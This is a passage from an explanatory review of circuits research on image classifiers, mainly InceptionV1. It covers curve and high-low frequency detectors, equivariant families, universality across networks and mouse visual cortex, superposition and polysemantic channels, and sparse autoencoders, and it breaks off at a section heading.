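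Curve detectors also respond more strongly when there are short lines at right angles to the curve, on either side of it. The team called this combing and considered several possible causes, but nobody has properly explained it. It might arise because many real curves have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock. Combing might also help the network detect fur, or increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings.

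Their most interesting suggestion is that combing is a side effect of how the network separates a single line from a repeating texture. A texture has many parallel lines, so lines alongside the curve should reduce the response, but only up to a point. Detectors for the perpendicular direction could provide a simple way to do this. If they normally excite the curve detector, parallel lines remove some of that excitation by inhibiting them. Their output cannot fall below zero, so the reduction is limited. The side effect is that actual perpendicular lines excite the curve detector. The team did not favour any one of their explanations.

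Combing also caused a practical problem. When the researchers used attribution images to trace curves in photographs, unwanted short lines extended from the traced edges. They thought they could remove these lines by editing the circuit. They had not compared their method closely with existing curve-tracing programs, but they expected those programs to work better.

### Writing the weights by hand

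If this account of the circuit is right, someone who understands it should be able to build a curve detector without training one. The team did this by starting with empty layers and writing a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of channels over five layers, up to and including the curve detectors. They based the weights on their understanding of the algorithm and did not copy the trained ones. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) presented this as an answer to the question of how researchers know they aren't fooling themselves. He called it a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program without using the original code.

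This matters because copying 50,000 trained weights would reproduce the original behaviour without showing any understanding of it. But the person who wrote the program had spent a long time studying the original circuit, so although the hand-written network's numbers are independent of the trained weights, its design came from them.

*Curve Circuits* measured how the trained and hand-written channels responded to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written channels' responses approximated those of the trained ones, but unlike the trained channels, they were not robust to colour and texture. The trained shape detectors take input from more channels for texture and other cosmetic properties at each successive layer, and the simplified design does not reproduce this part of the circuit.

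Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the curve circuit as a case study in explaining AI systems the way biologists explain mechanisms. Under this approach, researchers divide a system into parts, work out what each part does, and may then reassemble them in a working model. The hand-written network is such a model. It is a demanding test of the explanation because a missing step, which could go unnoticed in a verbal account, would probably stop the network from detecting curves.

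The test shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient, since edges, lines and early curves, joined by weights that follow the rotation rule, can produce roughly the right responses to drawn curves. It does not show that InceptionV1 relies on nothing else, because two networks can respond alike to simple drawings and differently to photographs. The small weights that the design leaves out may matter more when a picture contains fur, shadows and other objects. The artificial detectors may also lack the erratic responses of the natural ones, even though the two roughly agree across radii and orientations. The weights of the trained network make it much more likely that the algorithm is the one InceptionV1 uses, since the team read the algorithm from those weights. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than either would be alone.

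A harder test would be to replace the trained channels in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and see how well the network still classifies photographs. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that one can replace the part of a network one has understood with hand-written weights, but he was describing the approach in general and gave no measurement. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure, because the network might do nearly as well with no curve detectors in mixed3b at all. Suppose that it classifies 70% of photographs correctly when intact, 68% without the ten channels and 69.5% with the hand-written ones. The replacement has then restored 1.5 of the 2 points lost, or 75%, which is much more informative than the half-point drop in overall accuracy.

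Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the curve circuit is not end-to-end, because it ends at a channel inside the network rather than at the network's output. All four of the team's claims, including causality, are about how pictures affect the curve channels. They do not address how much those channels affect InceptionV1's classification.

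## High-low frequency detectors, rotated copies and their recurrence in other networks

In mixed3a, the circuits team found fifteen channels that they had not expected. Each responds to fine texture on one side of its patch and smooth texture on the other. Curve detectors were easier to predict, because neuroscientists had already found them in animals, and anyone who knows that a network detects edges might expect it to join some of them into curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* names the fifteen channels after spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. It is high in close-cut grass and low in a clear sky.

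High-low frequency detectors are valuable partly because they were a surprise. They show that researchers can make sense of features they had not already thought of, so the circuits method can do more than confirm their guesses. The example is mild, because the detectors' purpose seems natural in hindsight. A camera focused on an object often leaves the background blurred, so a change from fine to smooth texture is a useful clue that the object ends there.

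### What the fifteen channels respond to

Feature visualizations of these channels show a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. Optimizing several images at once and rewarding variety still produced this contrast, so a second, unrelated trigger seems unlikely, at least for strong responses.

Many of the photographs that most activated mixed3a:136 showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the channel also responded to the text of a watermark, and to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen. It therefore seems to detect changes in texture, which often but not always coincide with the edge of an object.

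The team tested the detectors on drawn images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarser one in the other. They varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each channel responded to a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen together covered the full circle. Varying the ratio helped check that these preferences did not depend on one pair of textures. The article has no equivalent of the curve study's 800 hand-labelled patches, so it is less clear what weaker activations mean on ordinary photographs.

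### Two factors on opposite sides

A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine channels that detect fine texture with channels that detect smooth texture, both at any orientation, by placing them on opposite sides. Or it could refine channels that already detect a change of texture in a certain direction, much as the curve circuit refines early curves.

The weights fit the first route better. Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to mixed3a:110 either excite on the left and inhibit on the right, or do the reverse. The inputs with one pattern generally respond to fine textures and those with the other to smooth ones. The other detectors use the same two groups of inputs, with the spatial pattern rotated.

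Non-negative matrix factorization of the weights turns each group into a single factor, one for high frequency and one for low. A simplified detector with only two positions might have these weights:

| Factor | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 1 | −1 |
| Low frequency | −1 | 1 |

Suppose each factor outputs 1 where its kind of texture is present and 0 elsewhere. Fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the sides gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Fine texture everywhere gives 1 − 1 = 0, and so does smooth texture everywhere. Without the negative weights, a uniform texture would score 1, half as much as the proper pattern. In the real weights, the two factors are also nearly mirror images of each other.

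Factorization returns two factors whenever a researcher asks for two, so the factors needed a separate test. The team drew single-frequency patches, rotated them, and measured each factor's response. One factor responded more to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and orientation had little effect on either. This is good evidence for the labels, because the factorization did not require the factors to respond to frequency in general.

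This account leaves some details unexplained. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear in the feature visualizations. One input, conv2d2:181, detects a contrast between textures. If mixed3a:70 used that input's orientation, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle, along the boundary. Instead, they roughly follow the high-frequency pattern, perhaps because conv2d2:181 responds more strongly to fine texture.

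### What mixed3b does with them

The team ranked the channels of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. They combine several cues, including edges, changes of colour and the ends of lines. Most, such as mixed3b:345, respond regardless of which side has the finer texture, so they can detect objects that are either rougher or smoother than their background.

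Other channels use the same detectors to respond to bumps, divots, lines and curves. A negative weight means that a change of texture at a certain angle inhibits a shape detector, so the detector responds best if the surface continues unbroken there. The double boundary detector mixed3b:314 has positive weights where a boundary should be and negative weights where the object should be continuous.

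The figure of eight in twenty describes connections, not how much they matter when the network processes photographs. The article does not report removing the fifteen channels to measure how much boundary detection suffers. Edges and colour contrasts might make up for most of the loss.

### Families of transformed copies

The high-low frequency detectors, like the curve detectors, are rotated copies of one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found many more such families in InceptionV1 (*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, 2020).

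| Transformation | Examples | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines, edges, high-low frequency detectors | Mostly early layers |
| Scale | Circles | Small ones in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | One colour in the centre and the opposing colour around it | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Horizontal flip | Dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | Common in the middle layers |

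They call this equivariance. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as applying a matching transformation to its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Let x be a patch of a picture and f(x) the list of activations of ten evenly spaced curve detectors. If g rotates the patch by 36 degrees, each activation should move to the next detector in the list, so only the order of the activations changes. A function is invariant if its output doesn't change. For example, a detector for fine texture is approximately invariant to rotation.

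Real families fit the definition loosely. Some are missing copies. Others vary in ways that hardly count as transformations of the image, such as detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head. Symmetrical features also need fewer rotated copies. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors only have to cover 180 degrees, and detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

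Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. Moving both hues halfway around the colour wheel swaps them, which has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees.

### Three kinds of equivariant circuit

The rotated copies have related weights as well as related responses. Olah and colleagues classify the circuits connecting them by whether each circuit's inputs and outputs change when the image is transformed.

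**Invariant to equivariant.** The high-low frequency circuit turns features without an orientation into features that have one. The rotation rule of the curve circuit therefore no longer needs an angle for the input. With r as the weight's position in its grid and θ as the output channel's orientation, it becomes, for each factor,

W(r, θ) ≈ w(r turned back by θ)

Rotating the pattern w by 90 degrees turns a detector for fine texture on the left into one for fine texture at the top or bottom.

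The opposite kind of circuit, equivariant to invariant, combines rotated copies into a channel that responds about the same at any rotation. InceptionV1 builds a detector for a green spot on a purple background this way, from colour contrast detectors. Purple is to the left of green at the spot's left edge and to the right of green at its right edge. The spot detector has positive weights from each contrast detector on the side where its colours match the spot's edge, and negative weights on the opposite side. Rotating the picture changes which contrast detector responds at which position, but the sum stays about the same. The weights form the same pattern as in the high-low frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

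In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, both ends have an orientation, and the weights depend on the angle between them. A detector for horizontal lines is excited by colour contrasts with a horizontal boundary and inhibited by those with a vertical one. The signs are reversed for vertical lines. If φ is the angle of the colour boundary and θ is the angle of the line, cos 2(φ − θ) has the right form, because it is 1 when they are parallel, −1 when they are at right angles, and 1 again after half a turn. The real weights need not follow this curve exactly. The line detectors also respond to contrasts of any hue, so the circuit is equivariant to rotation and invariant to hue.

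In a circuit between two sets of colour detectors, the weights depend on the difference in hue instead of angle. Each earlier detector excites the later detector for the same hue, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has weights near zero to those for very different hues.

Olah and colleagues compare a family of copies to a function that a compiler has pasted into a program many times. Someone who recognises the repetition needs to understand the function only once. This reduces the work, but researchers still have to go through the channels to find the family, and one copy may have an exception that the others lack. Olah and colleagues also chose some examples for their clean weights and even spacing, so the examples show that these patterns exist in InceptionV1 but not how closely a typical family follows them.

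### A network with sixteen forced rotations

Convolution already builds one symmetry into the network, because it applies the same detector at every position. Researchers can build in others by forcing weights to be equal whenever two pairs of channels have the same relationship:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here T is a transformation such as a rotation, and T(a) is the copy of channel a that detects the transformed feature. In InceptionV1, training produces this equality only approximately.

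Olah and colleagues trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1 in which half of the channels had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. In mixed3b, the rotating half included counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1: detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp dents and bumps, and partings in fur. They regard this as a successful prediction and some protection against fooling themselves.

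The rotated copies are not evidence, because the design guaranteed them. The design didn't determine which features would fill the rotating half, and it is encouraging that they were the features researchers had already grouped into families. But the two networks had similar designs and learned from the same photographs, and the match is based on how the feature visualizations look. The forced network also had "abysmal" test accuracy, which Olah and colleagues attribute to a lack of tuning. The comparison suggests that the families are easy to learn, but it can't show that an accurate network needs them.

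A small experiment in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) trained a VGG11 network to give the same logits for a picture and its mirror image, without constraining its weights. In the second convolutional layer, mirroring the 128 filters and reordering their input channels gave nearly the same set of filters in a different order. The network had learned something close to the structure that a designer would have imposed. However, its training explicitly rewarded the symmetry, whereas InceptionV1's did not.

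### Finding the families automatically

The original work identified families by hand and worked mostly with single channels. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) automated the search in mixed3b with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The method uses 32 versions of each picture: sixteen rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. It predicts the activations on all 32 versions from the activations on the original alone, using a small number of learned features at a time.

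Each learned feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version. If there were only four rotations, a curve feature might have the blocks A, B, C and D, where each letter stands for the channels that detect the curve at that angle. A line feature would have A, B, A and B, because a line looks the same after half a turn. Researchers can therefore find a feature's symmetry by comparing its blocks, without looking at pictures. In Gorton's examples, curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after half a turn.

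To find families, Gorton compared every pair of features at all 32 transformations and kept the highest similarity. On a map made from these scores, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families proposed in 2020. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct clusters, but their map used plain similarity, which doesn't count two rotated copies as alike, so the comparison favours the new method. The clusters still support the hand-made families, because training didn't use their labels. However, the results are mostly visual, and Gorton doesn't report how many features fit a family.

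### What would establish universality

Whether an understanding of InceptionV1 carries over to other networks depends on the universality claim in *Zoom In*, which covers both features and circuits. To establish the claim for features, Olah and colleagues say, researchers would have to characterise several features carefully and show that the same ones form in many networks. For circuits, they would have to find matching features in several layers of each network and show that the weights between them have the same structure.

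Channels in two networks can be highly correlated without detecting the same feature. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal in 2020 because they had done too little work comparing features across networks.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* added to that evidence the following year by showing similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each detector is a single channel, not a mixture of channels chosen to imitate one, and each network has its own family of detectors covering the full circle of orientations. The detectors also appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network, measured as the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

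The agreement in depth is striking for the deeper networks but less so for AlexNet, because it has few layers. A seven-layer network, for instance, has layers in this region only at depths of 14%, 29% and 43%.

All these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the shared training images might explain why their detectors are similar. In a version of AlexNet trained instead on Places, a collection of scenes, the team found only three candidate detectors, for different directions. This is weaker evidence than a complete family would be, but it suggests that the feature does not depend on ImageNet's categories.

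### One shared circuit

The article also reports that factoring the detectors' weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 gave a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor in each network, arranged on opposite sides with nearly symmetrical weights. This evidence meets part of the standard for a shared circuit because it compares weights as well as responses.

Part of this circuit is expected, because a channel that responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other must get information about both. But the networks could have refined earlier detectors that already had an orientation, and the factors show no sign that they did. The shared route is therefore evidence about how these networks learn.

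The evidence so far covers only one step between neighbouring layers in four convolutional networks, including InceptionV1, and the match was judged by eye. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces a curve feature through a longer sequence in a similar order, but does not show that the weights match. Researchers have shown that some early features recur across networks, but not that circuits do in general.

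### Do residual networks compute differently?

InceptionV1 passes everything through each successive layer. A residual network instead adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input. The running total, called the residual stream, can carry a feature past a block unchanged. If each block makes only a small correction to this total, there may be no clear step at which edges become curves, and circuit diagrams like those drawn for InceptionV1 could be misleading.

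The high-low frequency circuit in ResNetV2-50 doesn't resolve this objection, which concerns what happens when a block's output joins the stream. The circuit connects the first and second convolutions inside one block, where the network works much like any other convolutional network.

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied that step in the smallest standard residual network. For each channel, he optimised one image for the feature arriving from the stream and another for the feature that the block adds. He then compared how strongly the combined channel responded to each:

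mix ratio = response to the stream's image / response to the block's image

A high ratio means the old feature passes through largely unchanged, and a low ratio means the block overwrites it. A ratio near 1 means the channel responds to both the old feature and the new one. Longon found all three kinds of channel. The last block and the blocks that shrink the grid mostly overwrote their inputs, while the other blocks had a more even mix. Channels that passed features through had smaller weights in the block, so the network seems to preserve a feature by keeping the block's output small.

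Some of the mixed channels added a smaller version of a feature from the stream to a larger version from the block, so they respond to the feature at either size. Longon found such channels in four of the seven blocks he studied. InceptionV1 also has scaled copies of features in different layers, but it can't add them together in this way.

He tested for these channels by comparing their responses to the optimised images before and after enlarging or shrinking them. He warns that the test probably produces false positives, and he did not compare ResNet18 with an otherwise identical network without the residual stream. A follow-up, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), provides better evidence that the channels matter, because ablating them damaged the recognition of objects at different scales more than ablating random channels did.

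The objection therefore seems partly right. Residual networks can learn familiar features, and even build some of them in the same way inside a block, but they can also combine features in a way that InceptionV1 can't. A catalogue of features might carry over between the two designs more easily than a catalogue of circuits.

### Matching channels by their activations

Searching networks for a known detector is slow and can find only what researchers already have in mind. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) automatically searched eight models, five that analyse images (including two vision transformers) and three that generate them. It ran the same pictures through a generator and an analysing model, and correlated every channel of one with every channel of the other, over all pictures and positions. It kept a pair only if each channel was among the five best matches for the other. Channels in several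 models counted as shared if they all matched the same channel in the generator.

This typically gave around 50 shared concepts for a set of pictures. Some were objects or parts of objects, such as a fish or a hand, and others were contours, shading or colours. The models had different designs and training tasks, and some were trained without category labels, so this is much broader evidence than a few hand-picked detectors.

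Correlation can still confuse features that appear together, such as fur and dog bodies, and limiting the pictures to one category can make this worse. In pictures of a single dog breed, fur, ears and body nearly always appear together. Matching positions helps, because the ears and body occupy different parts of the picture. The study also used new images from the generator to check what a matched channel responded to, and in one case they showed that the concept was the colour red, not a hat.

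Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, repeated the search in much larger vision transformers, with up to 5 billion parameters. They compared image-analysing models with generators on 50,000 generated pictures, and required each unit in a pair to be the other's single best match. The number of shared units R grew with the total number of units N as

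R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

Larger models therefore had more shared units, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 units, a factor of 15. With α = 0.6, the number of shared units would grow about fivefold over that range, so their share of the total would fall by about two-thirds.

Networks with random, untrained weights produced very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. This control matters because the matching rule has no minimum correlation and might have found more pairs in larger networks simply because there were more units to choose from. Dravid and colleagues also found that shared units became more selective in larger models, while the rest still responded to a mixture of things.

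They suggest that networks give the most important features their own units and store less important ones in superposition. Two networks may then spread the same feature over different combinations of units, which this method would not count as a match. The falling share therefore applies only to single units and could hide features the networks have in common. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for such features by learning a common set of concepts across several vision architectures, instead of matching units afterwards.

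None of these searches compares weights. Two channels can respond alike because they perform the same computation, or because different computations happen to give similar outputs on natural images. So the searches provide evidence of shared features but little evidence of shared circuits.

### Similar cells in the mouse

*Zoom In* suggested a more ambitious test of universality, in which biologists would look in a brain for a feature first discovered in artificial networks. Finding one would be very strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

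Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice looking at photographs, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they then designed 20 images that differed as much as possible but that the network predicted would all excite it strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

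For many neurons, one part of these images always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. Images built this way produced 86% of the response to the original set, compared with 31% for images built by treating the whole area as texture. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part had the higher spatial frequency. Simulations of the two classic types of visual neuron showed almost no such difference.

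Ding and colleagues also tested the model on outlines of birds, with striped patterns replacing the bird and its background. Nearly all the modelled neurons (99.1%) preferred an image with a boundary, most often one marked only by a difference in spatial frequency. Most of the simulated classic cells preferred a single uniform pattern. The neurons therefore seem suited to the same task as the channels in mixed3a, although this test used the model, not the animals.

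The published paper says that the cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and that the two kinds of system may share this feature. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), went further and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both. The published abstract omits this claim, and the more cautious version fits the evidence better.

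The mouse neurons were more selective than the factors in InceptionV1, which respond to fine or smooth texture in general. The neurons' responses fell to 74% when Ding and colleagues substituted another neuron's texture, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed part with random pieces of photographs. The pattern was also widespread in the mouse, whereas the detectors make up only fifteen of the 256 channels in mixed3a.

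Less is known about how the mouse builds these cells. Ding and colleagues analysed 706 connected pairs of neurons, formed by 19 neurons and the cells they connect to. The receiving neurons tolerated more variation in their preferred images than the neurons that sent them input, which fits the idea that tolerance builds up in steps. The analysis does not show whether fine-texture and smooth-texture inputs arrive from opposite sides, as they do in InceptionV1.

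## Dog heads, cars and channels with several meanings

The detectors for curves and texture boundaries respond to simple patterns, but InceptionV1 has to recognise objects, including about a hundred breeds of dog. *Zoom In* also describes two circuits from deeper in the network, one for dog heads and one for cars. Olah and colleagues studied both much less thoroughly than the curve circuit. Their work on the car circuit also drew attention to a serious obstacle, which is that many channels respond to several unrelated things.

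### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1 detects dog heads with a circuit that spans four layers. Over three of them, separate channels respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, and the channels for one direction inhibit those for the other. Both pathways then excite channels that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They were surprised to find it, because the network could have used the simpler method of adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout without checking how they are arranged.

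A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head in one patch, and let w be the strength of the inhibition:

left = ReLU(L − w · R)

right = ReLU(R − w · L)

either = left + right

A clear left-facing head, with L = 1 and R = 0, gives an output of 1. A jumble of parts that fits both directions equally well, with L = R = 1, gives 2(1 − w) for any w up to 1. Without inhibition (w = 0), the jumble scores 2, twice as much as a real head. With w = 0.5 it scores 1, and with w = 1 it scores 0. When w = 1, the output is an exclusive or (XOR), which is on if exactly one of its inputs is on. Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties.

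Expanded weights would hide this structure, as they did for mixed3b:345. The expanded weight from L to the final channel is 1 − w, which approaches zero as the inhibition nears full strength.

The positions of the weights also make sense. Some channels detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only on the side where it belongs. In the last step, the region where a head excites the final channel extends from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs end up at the same point.

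The labels come from feature visualizations and dataset examples. The visualization of the final dog-head channel shows an impossible arrangement of dog parts, but the photographs that activate the channel support the label. The mirrored weights are good evidence for the two pathways, because so consistent a pattern of excitation and inhibition is unlikely to be chance, but they do not show how much the final channel depends on those pathways. Olah and colleagues mention that parts of the head also influence the later head detectors without passing through the left and right channels.

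They planned to analyse the circuit in a later article and test their theory by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles Distill lists in the circuits thread is about dog heads. The simplest such test would set the inhibitory weights between the pathways to zero. If the theory is right, the left-facing channels should then respond more to ambiguous heads, and the final channel should respond more to jumbled faces.

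### A car feature in dog channels

The car circuit starts with a channel in mixed4c. This channel has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its patch and from wheel detectors at the bottom, the same arrangement that Voss and colleagues illustrated.

Olah and colleagues found that the car channel in mixed4c excites several channels in the next layer that seem to respond mainly to other things, especially dogs, rather than a better car detector. Since mixed4c already has a channel for cars alone, this doesn't just mean that the network has trouble telling cars from dogs. They concluded that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, and called it superposition.

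Their explanation is that superposition saves channels. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same patch, later layers can work out which one is present, and no channel has to be reserved for cars. Suppose that channel A responds to long-snouted dogs, channel B responds to short-snouted dogs, and a car activates both. Three later channels can separate them again:

| In the patch | A | B | Long-snouted dog: ReLU(A − B) | Short-snouted dog: ReLU(B − A) | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
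|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-snouted dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-snouted dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two channels store three features. The first three rows are correct, but in the last row the network misclassifies two different dogs in one patch as a car because the features share channels.

This explanation is plausible, but the weights show only that the car signal enters the dog channels, not that a later layer recovers it. Some of these connections could be just interference weights. A later car channel that takes input from the right combination of dog channels would be more convincing evidence, as would a drop in accuracy on cars after ablating that combination, but Olah and colleagues report neither.

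### Nearly perpendicular directions

In the table, the car's direction is at 45 degrees to each dog's, so the features overlap a great deal. A larger layer can keep the overlap much smaller. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Perpendicular features do not interfere with each other, but a layer with n channels has room for only n of them. Olah and colleagues point out in a footnote that it has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions.

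A short argument shows why. Build each direction by choosing +1 or −1 at random for each of the n channels. For any two such directions, the probability that the cosine is further from zero than some limit ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than N² · e^(−nε²/2). If this is no more than 1, at least one set of N directions has no pair over the limit. This holds for any N up to

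N = e^(nε²/4)

With 512 channels, as in mixed4c, and a limit of 0.3, N is about 100,000, and every pair of these directions is within about 17.5 degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the number of channels squares N, to about 10 billion. But with 512 channels and a limit of 0.2, the formula guarantees only 167 directions, fewer than the 512 that could be exactly perpendicular, so the benefit depends heavily on how much overlap the network can tolerate. The formula also allows negative entries, which activations cannot have after a ReLU, so it is only a rough guide to how much a real layer can store.

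When features overlap, the error in reading one of them grows with the number of others active at once. Two random directions in 512 channels typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. If ten other features are active at full strength, the combined error is typically about 0.14, and with 100 it is about 0.44. Image classifiers seem well suited to superposition because few photographs contain more than a handful of the objects they can recognise.

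A channel that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels. Some channels must then take part in more than one feature, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out. But a channel can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a car activates channels A and B and a cat activates only A, then A is polysemantic even though there are just two features for two channels. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the connection by building small artificial networks that develop polysemantic units and are simple enough to understand fully.

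### One weight for 25 connections

The best-known polysemantic channel in InceptionV1 is mixed4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to Olah and colleagues, its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns, so the channel does not seem to detect something that all three have in common.

Such channels make weights very hard to interpret. Suppose mixed4e:55 has a weight of 0.6 to a later channel that responds to both sports cars and tigers. The connection might help the network recognise sports cars by their fronts, or tigers by their faces. The same weight also connects cat legs to sports cars, which is probably useless. If both channels had five meanings, a single weight would stand for 25 connections that nobody could examine separately.

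Channel attribution has a similar problem. In a photograph of a cat beside a car, we cannot tell from a high score for mixed4e:55 whether the cat or the car produced it. A map of where the channel contributed might show which, but it cannot separate meanings that appear in the same place.

Olah and colleagues called polysemantic channels a major challenge for the circuits programme. They hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network so that each unit had one meaning, or train networks without such channels.

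### Splitting a channel by its inputs

A channel that detects both dogs and mazes probably relies on different earlier channels for each. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to split one polysemantic channel into several "virtual" channels.

They take the 100 pictures that activate the channel most strongly. For each picture, they use activation times gradient to score how much every channel in the layer below contributed. They then group the lists of scores with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each list in the group whose average is closest. Each group becomes a virtual channel.

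For example, suppose the contributions of a fur channel and a line channel are (2.0, 0.1) and (1.8, 0.3) on two pictures of dogs, and (0.1, 1.9) and (0, 2.2) on two pictures of mazes. The group averages are (1.9, 0.2) for dogs and (0.05, 2.05) for mazes. A new picture with contributions (1.5, 0.4) is much closer to the dog average, so the method assigns it to the dog channel.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the last layer before the logits in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. One channel split into lipstick and boars, another into printed letters and orcas, and another into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To evaluate the groups, they cropped each picture to the part relevant to the channel and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers. Pictures were more alike within groups and less alike between groups than when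 they were sorted by the layer's activations. This held for all three networks and for two to five groups.

The comparison is informative because activations also reflect parts of a picture that don't matter to the channel. For example, one channel responded to vegetation on the horizon. Sorting by activations could put two such pictures far apart because one contained an aeroplane and the other a boat, whereas attribution is largely unaffected by these objects.

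The results also give a rough idea of how common polysemantic channels are. Splitting the pictures into two groups made a clear difference for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels in the last layer of ResNet-50. For most others, the difference was too small to suggest two distinct meanings. Dreyer and colleagues also showed five randomly chosen channels and judged three of them polysemantic, which suggests that the count depends heavily on how strictly one defines polysemantic.

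CLIP can separate images that a channel seems to treat as the same. One channel seemed to respond to triangular shapes, including dog ears and the sails of toy windmills, but CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the groups should reflect differences that people see or differences that matter to the network. The first would be easier to read, but the second seems closer to the purpose of studying circuits. The method also has no way of choosing the number of groups. Some channels had three meanings, which two groups could not separate properly.

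PURE also addresses only part of the problem that the car circuit raised. It can separate a dog channel's responses to cars from its responses to dogs. But if the car feature is spread over eight channels, PURE produces eight virtual car channels, each holding a fragment of the feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for the whole feature instead. It is a second network that rewrites the list x of all of a layer's activations at one position as

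x ≈ b + Σ f_i · d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. The directions are the same for every picture, unlike the groups that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* finds separately for each photograph. The network computes each feature's activation from x with another direction, e_i, and a constant, c_i:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

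There are usually several times as many features as channels, but only a few should be active at once. Gorton writes out a common way to train for this. If x̂ is the reconstruction, training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ f_i · |d_i|

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Including the length of d_i in the penalty means that a network cannot avoid it by making f_i small and d_i long.

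The value of λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. For a single feature with a true strength of a and a direction of length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 is set to zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list of active features but loses more of the weak ones.

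The penalty can also merge features. Suppose that two perpendicular features always appear together, each with a strength of 1. Representing them separately gives a penalty of 2λ, but one feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The merged version therefore has a lower loss, even if later layers use the two features for different purposes. So the learned features may not be the ones the network uses, even when the loss is low.

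Some sparse autoencoders control sparsity directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Researchers developed much of the work on sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a small language model.

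### Weights between learned features

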